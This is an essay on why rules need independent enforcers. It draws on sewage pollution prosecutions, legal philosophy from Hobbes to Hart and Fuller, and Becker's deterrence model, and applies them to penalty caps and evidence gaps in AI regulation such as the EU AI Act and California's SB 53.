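# Why rules need independent enforcers, and what follows for governing advanced AI

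## What enforcing a rule involves

Enforcement is everything people do to make others follow a rule or to penalize them for breaking it. It includes an inspector drawing a water sample, a prosecutor bringing the case, a judge deciding it and a bailiff collecting the fine. Compliance, by contrast, means doing what a rule requires for any reason, including habit, agreement with the rule or fear of losing customers.

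A common view in law and politics is that rules against harmful conduct bind only where someone independent can detect, prove and penalize breaches. "Independent" here means that the party under restraint cannot appoint, pay, direct or dismiss the enforcer, or withhold information from it. The view matters most for parties with the means to resist a rule, such as large companies, police forces, governments and, more recently, the developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It combines several claims, which are easiest to separate in the case of an ordinary rule.

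### A discharge limit, step by step

A factory may have a permit to release wastewater into a river up to a set limit. Treatment costs money, so the factory gains by skipping it. To penalize the factory for a breach, somebody must detect the breach, somebody must prove that this factory caused it, a court or agency must judge the case and set a sanction (a penalty such as a fine or the loss of the permit), and somebody must carry the sanction out. These five steps make up the enforcement chain. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2007) also lists five tasks, but its list ends with assessing whether the regulator's tools worked and changing them if they did not. This addition is useful because a regulator could complete every step against small polluters for years without noticing that it was missing the large ones.

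Detecting a violation depends heavily on the factory itself. According to GAO's *Clean Water Act* (2021), a report by the US Congress's audit office, more than 330,000 American facilities hold discharge permits. They measure and report their own discharges, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) automatically compares the reported figures with the limits. This check misses any facility that falsely reports staying within its limit. The report also found that nearly 11,000 facilities significantly exceeded their limits in 2018, and that the data the EPA receives are incomplete and contain errors.

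At Southern Water, a private sewage company in the south of England, spills went unreported for years. *Environment Agency v Southern Water Services Limited* (Johnson, 2021), in which the judge sentenced the company for 51 offences, describes a treatment works at Eastchurch. Its permit required it to treat 219 litres per second before diverting any flow to storm tanks, but somebody had fixed a board across the inlet channel, which held the flow to perhaps 100–130 litres per second. Untreated sewage left the site 257 times between 2010 and 2015, while the site's reports to the regulator, the Environment Agency, consistently showed no spills.

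Instruments in the river help, though polluters adapt to them. Zhao and Yuan (2026), in *Pollution in the Rain*, combined daily readings from 147 automatic stations in China with rainfall records for 2014 to 2019. The stations raise an alarm when the concentration of pollutants passes a threshold, and heavy rain lowers that concentration by diluting the river. After a storm, pollution fell where few factories stood upstream but rose where many did. Zhao and Yuan infer that firms store untreated wastewater in dry weather and release it when it rains. The inference is statistical, but they tested other explanations, such as runoff from farms, and news reports had already described factories doing this. The practice dropped sharply when national inspectors came for a month, but resumed within a month of their leaving.

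An alarm in a river can detect pollution without showing who released it. In November 2014, shellfish near Whitstable, on the Kent coast, tested high for E. coli. Environment Agency officers went to a Southern Water site and found in its diary a record of a 20-hour discharge that had ended the day before the samples were taken. They worked out from the tides that the sewage had probably passed over the oyster beds. Without the diary, the company could have blamed any other source of sewage on that coast.

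Late reporting can weaken proof almost as much as not reporting at all. *Environment Agency v Southern Water* (Johnson, 2026), a second case against the same company, covered a spill at Margate in July 2019. The company did not give effective notice until 32 hours and two tidal cycles had passed. The judge could not find, to the criminal standard of proof, that the harm was more than minor, and he accepted that the missing evidence might be due in part to the failure to report. The fine for that spill was about £604,000. On the judge's scale, the harm category the Agency had argued for would have produced £1,637,500.

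If nobody has the authority to judge whether the factory broke the rule, it can deny the agency's allegations and dispute the measurements for as long as it likes. Judging also protects a factory that did nothing wrong. But it is slow. Southern Water pleaded guilty in April 2025 to offences from 2019 to 2021 and was sentenced in July 2026.

If a fine is too small, the factory can pay it and carry on. Courts fined Southern Water £200,000 in 2013, £500,000 in 2014 and £2 million in 2016, and in 2021 Johnson found that fines of this size had had no effect on its offending. He started from the guideline figure of £1 million for a deliberate offence causing major harm and multiplied it by 2.5 for the company's size. He then raised it to £7 million for aggravating factors such as earlier convictions and obstruction, and lowered it to £6 million for mitigation. Sixteen treatment works at £6 million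 each, plus £3 million for the overflow near Whitstable, came to £99 million. He added the £36 million he estimated the company had earned for sewage treatment it did not carry out, then took off a third for the guilty pleas, which left a fine of £90 million. The earlier fines were small compared with the £36 million gain, although that gain came from many more sites than those fines covered.

A regulator must also collect the fines it imposes, however large they are. In May 2025 Ofwat (2025), the economic regulator of water companies in England and Wales, imposed penalties of £122.7 million on Thames Water. In August it agreed to a payment plan under which the company would pay a fifth by the end of September. Payment of the rest depends on the company's finances, with a final deadline of 31 March 2030, as LBC's *Thames Water to pay fifth of record £122.7m fines* reported. A factory that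 cannot pay is partly protected from any fine, and so is one that a town cannot do without.

### What an enforcer needs

An enforcer's capacity is what it needs to complete the chain: legal powers, staff with the right expertise, access to information, money, willingness and, as a last resort, force. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a checklist for comparing countries' AI policies, assesses oversight bodies on much the same things, including statutory independence, broad investigative powers and dedicated funding. An enforcer can lose any of these without a change to the statute.

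The people who need an enforcement power may not hold it, even though powers seem the safest part of enforcement because legislatures write them down. The EPA, for example, relies on the US Department of Justice to file its lawsuits. An internal memo can also restrict the use of a power. In March 2025 the EPA told its staff that they needed headquarters' agreement before enforcing any rule that the new administration was reconsidering, according to National Law Review's *EPA's Revised National Enforcement and Compliance Initiatives*, though the rules remained in force.

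Staff can leave. NPR's *Trump's EPA issues record low legal actions against polluters, watchdog group finds* (2026) reported that at least a third of the lawyers in the Justice Department's environment division left within a year. A legislature can just as easily withdraw money, keeping the discharge limit but no longer paying for the laboratory that tests the samples.

Southern Water employees denied Environment Agency officers access to information. They refused to let the officers take documents that the officers had a legal power to seize, and refused to answer questions that they had a legal duty to answer. The employees acknowledged that this was a crime and said that managers or the company's solicitor had told them to do it. Courts later convicted three of them of obstruction. When a company refuses to cooperate, inspectors can ultimately rely on police to open a gate and bailiffs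 to remove property. Inspectors rarely need such force, but a company that knew it would never be used could keep refusing.

An enforcer's willingness to act is the hardest part of enforcement to observe from outside. In December 2025 the EPA adopted a "compliance first" policy. According to Inside Climate News' *Under Trump, EPA's Enforcement of Environmental Laws Collapses, Report Finds*, the policy reserves formal action mainly for cases where working with the suspected violator has failed or would be too slow. The agency presents this as a faster way to achieve compliance, while critics see it as a retreat from enforcement.

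Environmental Integrity Project's *Environmental Enforcement Plummets in the First Year of Trump's Second Term* reports that the Justice Department filed 16 civil suits against polluters for the EPA in that year, 76 percent fewer than in President Biden's first year. The EPA called the report erroneous and said it had concluded more cases that year than the Biden administration had in its last. Both counts could be right, because cases often conclude in a later year than they began. The Project, a watchdog group, acknowledges that an administration's first year is hard to measure. Inspections for water pollution fell by only 5 percent in 2025, according to an analysis of EPA data in The New Republic's *The Quiet Way Trump Has Made Life Easier for Polluters*. If these counts hold up, they suggest that enforcement, at least for water, weakened mostly in the steps after detection.

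### Three claims that sound like one

"Our nation's environmental laws are meaningless when EPA does not enforce the rules," the Project's director, Jen Duggan, told NPR. Taken literally, that is a statement about what a law is. Duggan went on to say that weak enforcement would expose more Americans to illegal pollution, which is a prediction about what polluters will do (and pollution can only be illegal if the law still counts for something). People slide between the two all the time, and often add a third. Set apart, the claims are these:

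- The conceptual claim: a rule that nobody enforces is not law.
- The causal claim: a rule that nobody enforces will not change conduct when the people it restrains have strong interests in breaking it.
- The independence claim: enforcement works only if the enforcer is independent of the party it restrains.

Someone can accept that an unenforced rule has little effect without accepting that it isn't law. The Eastchurch permit had little effect on how much sewage the works treated between 2010 and 2015, yet in 2021 the court regarded the discharges of those years as offences at the time they happened. The judge and both sides' lawyers took the permit to have been law throughout. Philosophers dispute whether a whole legal system that never used force could still be law, but the claim that a single neglected rule isn't law fits badly with what courts do.

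Some of the best evidence for the causal claim comes from the same Chinese rivers. A monitoring station registers only what enters the water upstream of it, so He, Wang and Zhang (2020), in *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, compared factories just upstream of stations with factories just downstream. Local officials' careers depended partly on the readings, so they had reason to press the upstream factories and leave the others alone. According to the University of Chicago's research summary, *Productivity in Polluting Industries*, the upstream factories emitted 57 percent less. They were also 24 percent less productive, a gap that opened only in 2003, when new water-quality targets came in. Enforcement is the likely cause, because factories a few kilometres apart on one river are otherwise fairly alike. However, the study compares more enforcement with less where compliance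 was expensive, so it provides little evidence about rules that people have only weak reasons to break.

The study suggests that "only if" is too strong a claim about independence. The upstream water got cleaner without any reform that made local officials more independent of local industry. The officials seem to have responded to a measurement their superiors used to judge them, and they enforced the rules about as far as the instrument could detect pollution. A more defensible claim would be that an enforcer with reasons to be lenient will be lenient wherever nobody else can see.

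### Three ways for enforcement to fail

An enforcer may be absent or weak. Ofwat opened an investigation into sewage companies in 2021 but had made no final enforcement order from it by December 2024, according to *Strengthening storm overflow regulation* by the law firm Burges Salmon. More staff, more money, clearer powers or a greater willingness to act can fix this kind of failure.

Enforcement is less effective where the enforcer depends on the party it regulates or has to keep working with it. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compared public and private facilities under two American statutes, the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act. Public facilities broke the law significantly more often, and regulators were less likely to penalise them when they did. The higher rate of violations may have other causes, such as the political difficulty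 public bodies face in paying for compliance. The difference in penalties is more direct evidence about the enforcer, and Konisky and Teodoro attribute it partly to the political risk a regulator takes when it punishes a fellow agency. Doubling the regulator's staff would not remove that risk.

In the worst case, the enforcer itself breaks the rules. England has a mild example. In December 2024 the Office for Environmental Protection (OEP), a watchdog over public authorities, found that the environment ministry, the Environment Agency and Ofwat had all failed to comply with environmental law on sewage overflows. The Agency had set permit conditions too weak to satisfy the law, so a company could comply with its permit and still discharge more than the law allowed. Ofwat had failed in a legal duty to make enforcement orders. The OEP could issue formal notices to all three and threaten court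 action, and it later reported that the ministry had replaced its guidance and Ofwat had taken action against several companies as a result. The problem is much harder when a police force or security service breaks the law and no other body has power over it.

An enforcer who breaks the law is different from one who faithfully applies an unjust law. Suppose the legislature sets the factory's pollution limit so high that a village downstream cannot drink the water. An inspector who checks that limit honestly and passes the factory has broken no rule. The villagers' complaint is against the legislature, and a court that holds inspectors to the law cannot help them unless a constitution gives them grounds to challenge the limit. The court could help them against an inspector who took a bribe from the factory. Independent, well-funded enforcement restrains corrupt inspectors, but it also makes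 a bad law more harmful, because nobody can persuade the enforcer to spare the people it hurts. The rule of law, meaning published rules that bind officials as well as everyone else, is therefore compatible with unjust rules.

### Why the question arises for AI

A few companies and states control the most capable AI systems and hold most of the evidence about them. Outsiders can test a river for a factory's pollution, but they have much less to examine when a developer uses an AI system only inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them. The problem is partly circular. To show that a law covers a system, a regulator may need facts such as the computing power used to train it, but it often cannot demand those facts until it has shown that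 the law applies.

Private litigants face a similar circular problem. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, describe disputes in which a claimant must justify access to a model or its logs with information that only the developer has. They report that courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of 24 proceedings over access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA evidence in criminal trials. A regulator with inspection powers might do better if its staff can interpret what it obtains, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the European Union's enforcers are short of such staff. When a government uses the system, the party that holds the evidence may also command the police.

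## Can law bind people without force?

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". The line is a slogan for the conceptual claim that a rule nobody enforces is not law, but Hobbes's reasoning was mostly about trust. When two people agree to an exchange, whoever does their part first takes a risk, because the other can keep the benefit and break the promise. Hobbes thought promises were too weak to restrain greed or anger, so nobody could safely go first unless both sides feared a power that would punish a breach. This argument is about what people will do and does not settle what counts as law. Still, Hughes (2013), in *Law and the Entitlement to Coerce*, lists Hobbes among those who held that there can be no law without a coercive sanction.

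Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, also started from psychology. According to *How to Explain Things with Force* (Greenberg, 2016), he emphasised coercion because he believed that people would usually put self-interest ahead of legal commands if there were no sanctions. His follower John Austin made coercion part of the definition of law. Austin defined a command as an expressed wish that someone act or refrain from acting, together with a threat of harm if they do not comply. A command is a law if it is general and comes from a sovereign, meaning a person or group whom most of society habitually obeys and who habitually obeys nobody else. Woodbury-Smith (2020), in *The Nature of Law and Potential Coercion*, quotes Austin's account of duty, "it is only by the chance of incurring evil that I am bound". For Austin, even a tiny chance of a tiny harm was enough. A discharge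 permit would therefore still be law if an agency rarely enforced it, but not if nobody would ever enforce it.

### Hart's objections

The Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart was the most influential critic of this view. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) compared Austin's sovereign to a gunman who demands money from a great many people, all used to paying. Hart thought the comparison left out most of what makes law distinctive, and he developed this argument in *The Concept of Law* (1961).

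Many laws do not order anyone to do anything. England's Wills Act of 1837 requires two witnesses for a will. Signing a will without them is not an offence, but the will has no legal effect. Rules about contracts and marriages work the same way, as do rules that give courts their jurisdiction. A defender of Austin can reply that the loss of legal effect is itself a sanction. In *The Variety of Laws*, a chapter of the book, Hart answers that the rule against theft would still set an intelligible standard without its punishment, namely that people should not steal, whereas no witness rule would remain if wills were valid without witnesses. Sanctions also exist to discourage conduct, and contract law is not meant to discourage informal promises.

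The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen tried another way of reducing all law to force. He held that, strictly speaking, there is no law against murder, only a law directing officials to punish murderers. On this view, every other legal rule is part of a similar direction to officials. Hart objected that this was no better than treating the rules of a game as instructions to the umpire and scorer. One can describe cricket that way, but the description leaves out how players use the rules to decide what to do.

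Enforcement itself depends on rules that confer powers, because some rules must already be in place before anyone counts as an enforcer. Without a rule giving them the power to seize documents, the Environment Agency officers at Southern Water would have had no more right than a stranger to take the company's papers.

Hart's next objection concerns the word "obligation". The gunman's victim was obliged to hand over the money, but nobody would say he had an obligation to. Hart argues in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules* that a conscript who has fled abroad or bribed the police still has an obligation to report for service, although he runs no risk of punishment. We can say this without contradicting ourselves, which would be impossible if "obligation" meant a likely penalty.

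Treating obligations as predictions has a deeper problem. Someone who only recorded traffic could learn that cars tend to stop when a light turns red, but would miss that drivers treat the light as a reason to stop and think a driver who ignores it deserves criticism. Hart called the drivers' attitude the internal point of view. It also fits what courts do. The judge who fined Southern Water gave the company's offences as his reason for the fine, and it would be odd to describe him as predicting his own conduct.

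Officials are the hardest case for Austin. In *The Foundations of a Legal System*, Hart sets two minimum conditions for a legal system to exist. Citizens must generally obey its rules, for any motive, including fear. Officials must also jointly accept the rules that determine what counts as law and how to change and apply it. Hart called the most basic of these the rule of recognition. In Britain, it is that whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. Judges cannot follow this rule only out of fear. They have to treat it as a common standard and regard a colleague who departs from it as making a mistake.

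Hughes repeats an example from the legal scholar Lawrence Sager. The law binds the justices of the US Supreme Court when they decide cases, yet nobody punishes them for an opinion that fails to follow it. Congress can impeach justices, but it rarely does, so impeachment can hardly be what makes the law bind them.

Threats cannot explain the conduct of every official, because nobody threatens whoever makes the last threat. Many officials do face dismissal or prosecution, though, and Hart did not think that officials who accept the rules must do so on principle. He allowed for habit, long-term self-interest and the wish to do as others do.

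### When officials ignore their own statutes

A legal system that depends on officials accepting its rules may not survive if they stop following them. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller took this point further than Hart did. In *The Morality of Law*, Fuller (1964) describes a king called Rex who fails to make law in eight ways. For example, his rules are kept secret, contradict one another, or differ from what officials actually do. Every real system has some gap between its declared rules and what officials do, but Fuller argued that a total failure in any of the eight respects produces something that is not a legal system at all.

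Fuller had already applied this thought to Nazi Germany in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), a reply to Hart's essay of the same year. He described a dictatorship whose judges generally disregarded the terms of the laws they claimed to enforce, and which used retroactive statutes to legalize its illegal acts. He had no difficulty denying that such a system was law.

The two men also argued over a particular case. In 1944 a German woman who wanted to be rid of her husband denounced him for insulting Hitler while home on leave. A court sentenced him to death, though the authorities sent him to the front instead. In 1949 a West German court convicted her of unlawfully depriving him of his freedom. Hart understood the judges to have declared the Nazi statute void because it offended the conscience of decent people. He thought it more honest to say that the statute was law but too evil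 to obey, and to punish her, if at all, under an openly retrospective law. (He later accepted that he had relied on a misleading report of the judgment.)

Part of Fuller's answer was that the statute dealt mainly with remarks made in public or likely to reach the public, whereas this man had spoken privately to his wife. If Fuller was right, the Nazi court had stretched a wicked law to reach someone its terms did not clearly cover.

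In *Laws and Morals* Hart conceded much of Fuller's general point. People cannot follow rules they cannot understand or rules made only after they have acted. But he added that meeting such requirements was "unfortunately compatible with very great iniquity". A regime can word a monstrous statute clearly, publish it and apply it exactly as written.

Hart's theory leads to a conclusion close to Fuller's about a regime whose officials ignore its statutes. A single statute can remain valid while nearly everyone disregards it. But if officials routinely set statutes aside and no other official regards this as a lapse, enactment is no longer their test of what the law is. They may be following another rule, such as that the leader's wishes prevail. Or they may share no rule, in which case the legal system has broken down, though Hart thought no exact moment marks its end. Either way, the regime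 may still have ample force, so force cannot be sufficient for law.

### Why a legal system needs some sanctions

None of this makes sanctions unnecessary, as Hart recognized. His 1958 essay rejected the idea that every law needs a sanction, but called it "at least plausible" that a legal system must provide sanctions for some of its rules. *Laws and Morals* explains why. People are vulnerable to attack and roughly equal in strength. They care about others only up to a point, need scarce goods, and are often tempted to put an immediate gain first. Most can see the benefits of mutual restraint, but without sanctions, those who restrained themselves would be at the mercy of those who did not.

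This is close to Hobbes's problem of who goes first, but Hart gives force a smaller role. In his account, sanctions reassure people willing to obey that others will not exploit them, but need not be the usual motive for obedience. Hart called the need for sanctions a "natural necessity", meaning that it lasts as long as human beings and their circumstances stay roughly as they are.

In this argument, rough equality gives people a reason to accept restraint. It also makes sanctions workable, because the supporters of the rules can together overpower the few who break them. If some were vastly stronger than the rest, Hart argued, trying to punish them would be at least as dangerous as the conduct it was meant to stop. His example was relations between states, where unequal strength had confined law to matters that did not touch vital interests. He still saw good reason to call international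 law "law", and states do have milder methods, such as outcasting, which means shutting a violator out of the benefits of cooperation. Hart's argument suggests that sanctions may be hardest to apply where people need them most, such as against a government or a very powerful company.

The philosopher Kenneth Himma thinks Hart conceded too little. In a 2016 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, he argues that a legal system must, by definition, authorise coercion for breaches of some of the rules that govern citizens. This view is much weaker than Austin's because it covers only some rules and requires only that officials be permitted to use coercion, not that they ever do.

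Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, gave the standard counterexample: a society of angels with no wish to disobey. They would still need a legislature to coordinate what they do and courts to settle honest disagreements, such as who should pay when a tree damages a neighbour's property. Himma replies that people built the concept of law out of their own legal practices, which exist largely to keep the peace among self-interested beings competing for scarce goods. He sees nothing in those practices that supports extending the word to angels. Woodbury-Smith objects that Himma infers what every possible legal system must do from what every known one has done. She prefers to call law "coercion-apt", meaning that it can be reasonable to back law with coercion, whereas backing morality with coercion seems unreasonable.

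Hughes gives an example involving morally very good people rather than angels. A deliberative body publishes a code of property rules, revises it in response to complaints, and finds that a large majority follow it. Somebody who would do better under a different code still has no good excuse for ignoring this one, since everyone needs a single set of rules about who may use what. The code binds people partly because the body adopted it, even though nobody has threatened them. Denying that this is law seems strained, though Himma could fairly say that such people are not much like us.

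Himma describes conceptual disputes as largely terminological, and this one matters little for governing human beings. The word "authorise" matters more, because a legal system could authorise enforcement, and so satisfy Himma's condition in full, while its agencies never imposed a fine. The EPA's 2025 memo, for example, restricted enforcement without repealing any law. Even if Himma is right about the concept, then, the existence of a law does not show that anyone will enforce it.

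### Do people obey without threats?

Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar, accepted that law without coercion is possible but thought philosophers had made too much of this possibility. In *The Force of Law*, Schauer (2014) compared coercion in law to flight in birds. Some birds cannot fly, but an account of birds that ignored flight would be poor. He also claimed that few people obey a law simply because it is the law, so coercion is probably the main source of law's effect on behaviour.

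The best-known evidence on the other side comes from the psychologist Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone in 1984 and 804 of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke laws against speeding, illegal parking, littering, noise, drunk driving and shoplifting. He also asked how likely they thought they were to be caught, how wrong they considered each act, and whether they regarded the authorities as legitimate, which for Tyler included feeling a duty to obey. Belief that an act was wrong predicted compliance best. Legitimacy also predicted it, and fear of punishment mattered less.

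Yasmin Dawood, a law professor, sets out Schauer's objection in *Coercion and the Law*, in the New Rambler Review. People who don't shoplift because they think stealing is wrong would presumably not shoplift even if no statute prohibited it. To isolate the influence of law, a researcher would have to find people who think that, apart from the law, they should do something other than what it requires, and who expect no sanction for doing so. Tyler's survey was not designed to find such people. The six offences it asked about also offer little gain, and people may understate their own lawbreaking to an interviewer.

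His questions about legitimacy come closest to what Schauer wanted. One asked whether people should obey the law even when it goes against what they think is right. But people can agree with this in an interview without having to act on it. Schauer cites an experiment about a teacher who breaks a rule requiring anonymous grading when following it would produce an injustice. Subjects favoured following rules in the abstract but preferred the good outcome in the concrete case. As Dawood points out, a school rule is not a law, and in a related study lawyers judged the teacher more harshly when the rule was mandatory than when it was advisory.

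Schauer also points to people who skip jury duty, dodge fares and never license their pets. He cites a noncompliance rate of about 50 percent on income that is not subject to withholding and that nobody else reports. This suggests that few taxpayers pay purely out of respect for the tax code. But tax evasion carries serious criminal penalties, as Dawood observes, so the figure is equally good evidence that having a penalty in law does not secure obedience. Schauer defines coercion broadly, counting rewards as sanctions and even locks on doors as coercive, which makes it easier to find coercion behind most compliance.

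Schauer considers two ways law might change conduct, through fear of sanctions or through obedience to law just because it is law. Greenberg argues that he misses a third, in which a law alters the facts on which ordinary moral reasons depend. Suppose a new law divides a river's capacity to absorb waste among the factories along it. Because the law has created these shares, an owner who exceeds one now takes unfair advantage of neighbours who kept to theirs. The owner can see this without fearing a fine or having any special reverence for law. Coercion may still help, because it is much easier to ask one owner for restraint when the others are not getting away with cheating. Greenberg accepts that coercion plays an important part in explaining how legal systems create moral reasons.

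### What survives

A single rule can be law without a sanction behind it. But Hart was right that a legal system as a whole has to provide sanctions for some of its rules, given roughly what people are like.

The causal claim remains almost unchanged, mainly because Tyler's evidence hardly tests it. The claim is about parties with strong interests in breaking a rule. A Chicago driver who parked legally gave up a few minutes, whereas Southern Water gained millions by breaking its permits.

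The claim that rules need independent enforcers can't apply to every official. An enforcer who depends on the party it restrains may well be lenient, and nothing in Hart or Fuller suggests otherwise. But some officials must follow rules that nobody can force on them, so no legal system could exist if every official needed an independent enforcer above them.

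## How the chance and size of a penalty change conduct

Southern Water earned about £36 million for sewage treatment that it never carried out. Whether the threat of a fine could have outweighed this gain depends on the size of the fine and the company's chance of having to pay it. The standard way of combining the two comes from the economist Gary Becker. His essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. On this view, offenders may have the same motives as other people but more to gain or less to lose.

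Let g be the gain from breaking a rule, p the probability of punishment and F the penalty in money. With probability 1 − p the offender simply keeps g. With probability p they keep g but pay F. On average, then, breaking the rule brings in

(1 − p)g + p(g − F) = g − pF.

Economists call people who care only about this average risk-neutral. Such people will obey when it is below zero, that is, when pF > g. If Southern Water had cared about nothing else, the threat of the £90 million fine it eventually received would have outweighed the gain only if the company had thought its chance of paying was above 40 percent.

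### Why rare but huge penalties look cheap

Because the condition multiplies p by F, a government could halve the chance of punishment and double the fine without changing a risk-neutral company's reason to obey. This would save money, because inspections and trials use up people's time, while a fine only moves money from one party to another. Becker therefore put the social cost of a fine at about zero. The cheapest policy would then be to catch very few offenders and fine them enough to ruin them. This would deter people who dislike risk even more, since a small chance of ruin worries them more than a large chance of a modest fine with the same average loss. Becker thought the saving might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts so harshly while catching few offenders.

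All of this assumes that the penalty, F, can rise without limit. If a company gains £10 million from a breach and has a 1 percent chance of being punished, the penalty would have to exceed £1 billion to deter it. But if the company is worth £300 million, that is the most it can lose, so its expected penalty is at most £3 million, however large a fine the court announces. Thames Water's payment plan was a mild example of this limit.

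Courts may also hesitate to impose a penalty that would close a company or that seems out of proportion to the breach. If judges demand stronger proof before they impose a ruinous fine, raising the size of the penalty, F, lowers the chance of it, p, and the two changes partly cancel.

Delay also reduces the penalty. The criminologist Daniel Nagin notes in *Deterrence*, a review of research on crime, that paying a fine later is always an advantage. Southern Water was fined £604,000 for the Margate spill seven years after it happened. A company that can earn 8 percent a year on its money would need to set aside only about £350,000 at the time of the spill to pay that fine.

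### A worked example

Legislatures usually cap fines as well. Suppose an AI developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could save €60 million by skipping a duty under the EU's AI Act, such as a safety evaluation of a new model. *Article 101* of the act, which the European Commission publishes online, caps fines for providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many kinds of task) at 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The most this developer could be fined is €600 million, so the threat outweighs the saving only if the developer thinks its chance of paying is above 10 percent.

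That threshold is harder to reach than it may sound, because p covers the whole enforcement chain. Nagin describes it as a product of conditional probabilities, such as the chance of being caught and the chance of prosecution once caught. If there are five steps from detecting a breach to collecting the fine, and each succeeds 60 percent of the time given that the previous one did, all five succeed about 8 percent of the time. The fine is also likely to be below the maximum, because the Commission has to keep its fines proportionate and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce them. If the likely fine is €200 million, the threshold for p rises to 30 percent.

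A large developer that breaks SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, faces a civil penalty of at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. A developer that saves $60 million through one violation is still $59 million ahead even if it is certain to pay the maximum. To turn that gain into a loss, the state would have to prove more than 60 violations and win the maximum for each, and the section does not specify how to count them.

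Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million while amending the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis, but even $10 million would not have offset this saving. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that an earlier bill tied penalties to the cost of the computing power involved, with a maximum of 10 percent of that cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. If the computing power cost $1 billion, a first penalty could have reached $100 million, enough to outweigh the saving if p exceeded 60 percent.

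Many of the duties in the law that passed are cheap. Publishing a document or reporting an incident may cost a developer much less than $1 million, so the cap could be high enough for these duties. It looks far too low for a developer's duty to follow its own published safety framework, because that can mean running expensive tests or holding back a model that is ready to sell.

### Reputation and liability

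A company that breaks a rule can lose more than the fine. Nagin points out that individuals may suffer far more from the disapproval of friends and family and the loss of social and economic standing than from the sentence, and that an arrest alone can cause both. For a company, the nearest equivalent is customers, investors and staff leaving. If e is the chance that a breach becomes public and R is the value of the business the company then loses, the condition for obeying becomes pF + eR > g.

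A breach can become public without a judgment, so e can be much larger than p. In the California example, if the breach has an even chance of becoming public, a loss of business worth a little over $120 million would outweigh the saving even without a fine. That is about 0.6 percent of annual sales for a developer that sells $20 billion a year. But customers have more reason to leave over harm to themselves than over harm to strangers, and sometimes they cannot leave. Households on the south coast of England, for example, had no other company to take their sewage.

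Liability, the duty to compensate people one has injured, has the advantage of growing with the harm. California's cap does not limit it, because the act leaves other legal duties in place. However, victims can sue only if they know they have been harmed and can show who did it, which is difficult when the developer holds the evidence. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, whether in compensation or in fines.

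### Certainty against severity

In Becker's model, raising the chance of a penalty by some percentage has the same effect on a risk-neutral offender as raising its size by the same percentage. Research on crime suggests that the two effects are far from equal in practice. Nagin picks out five studies of imprisonment as convincing, and the three that deal with young offenders or gun crime found no deterrent effect from harsher sentences. Lee and McCrary, for instance, looked for a sudden drop in offending in Florida at age 18, when young people start to face adult courts, and found almost none.

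Helland and Tabarrok did find a deterrent effect in California, where a third serious felony could bring 25 years or more in prison. They compared people convicted of two such felonies to people who were tried for a second but convicted of a lesser offense. Arrest rates were about 20 percent lower among those facing the long sentence. But the cost of imprisoning people for that long probably far exceeded the benefit of preventing those crimes.

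The fifth study, a randomized trial by Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski, found that an imminent threat of jail, even for a short time, was a powerful incentive for people to pay overdue court-ordered fines. Nagin infers that a small amount of punishment deters a good deal, but that lengthening an already long sentence adds very little deterrence. In another review, Durlauf and Nagin similarly find little evidence that more severe punishment deters crime, but substantial evidence that more certain punishment does.

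Becker knew that judges considered certainty more important than severity, and concluded that offenders must like risk. Nagin's simpler explanation is that getting caught harms offenders socially, whatever the sentence. He also notes that nearly all the evidence concerns the chance of being caught, so it does not show that making conviction or imprisonment more certain after an arrest would have the same effect.

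The studies that found little effect from harsher penalties mostly examined years added to sentences that were already severe, so they don't show that the size of corporate fines hardly matters. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter a company that saves $60 million by breaking the rule, even if it were certain to pay, so a larger fine might matter a great deal.

### Police who appear and disappear

The effect of enforcement is hard to estimate because governments send police to places where crime is high, which can make police look like a cause of crime. *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2004) avoids this problem by studying police who were posted to places for reasons unrelated to ordinary crime. In July 1994 a bomb destroyed the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires and killed 85 people. A week later the government put 24-hour police guards on Jewish and Muslim buildings.

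Researchers counted car thefts from April to December on 876 city blocks, 37 of which contained a building under police guard. On those 37, thefts fell by 75 percent relative to blocks more than two blocks from a guard. They found no fall on blocks one or two away. Imprisoning thieves would have reduced theft everywhere, so the local effect suggests that thieves saw the police and stayed away.

In their reanalysis, also titled *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, Donohue, Ho and Leahy ask whether the thieves just moved to nearby blocks. They split the unguarded blocks into those within three blocks of a guarded building and those further away. Thefts rose on the near blocks relative to the guarded ones, while the guarded and far blocks were indistinguishable. The government had also restricted parking outside the guarded buildings, so there may have been fewer cars to steal. Donohue and colleagues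 conclude that the data do not allow firm inferences. The original estimate of about 0.08 fewer thefts per guarded block each month also amounts to only roughly 15 fewer thefts in total over five months.

If displacement is the right explanation, thieves responded to the risk of being caught by stealing elsewhere, and the guards may not have reduced theft in the city as a whole. Chinese factories responded similarly when they held back their wastewater and released it on rainy days.

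Denmark offers a cruder test, because the German occupiers disbanded its police force on 19 September 1944. The Copenhagen Post (2014) reports that they arrested 1,967 of about 10,000 officers and sent them to camps, though Nagin writes that they arrested the whole force. The police stopped functioning and, according to Statistics Denmark, resumed normal service only on 13 May 1945. Nagin writes that robbery rose sharply while fraud changed less. Trolle (1945), in *Syv Maaneder uden Politi* ("Seven Months Without Police"), also describes rising crime that autumn and more robberies by November.

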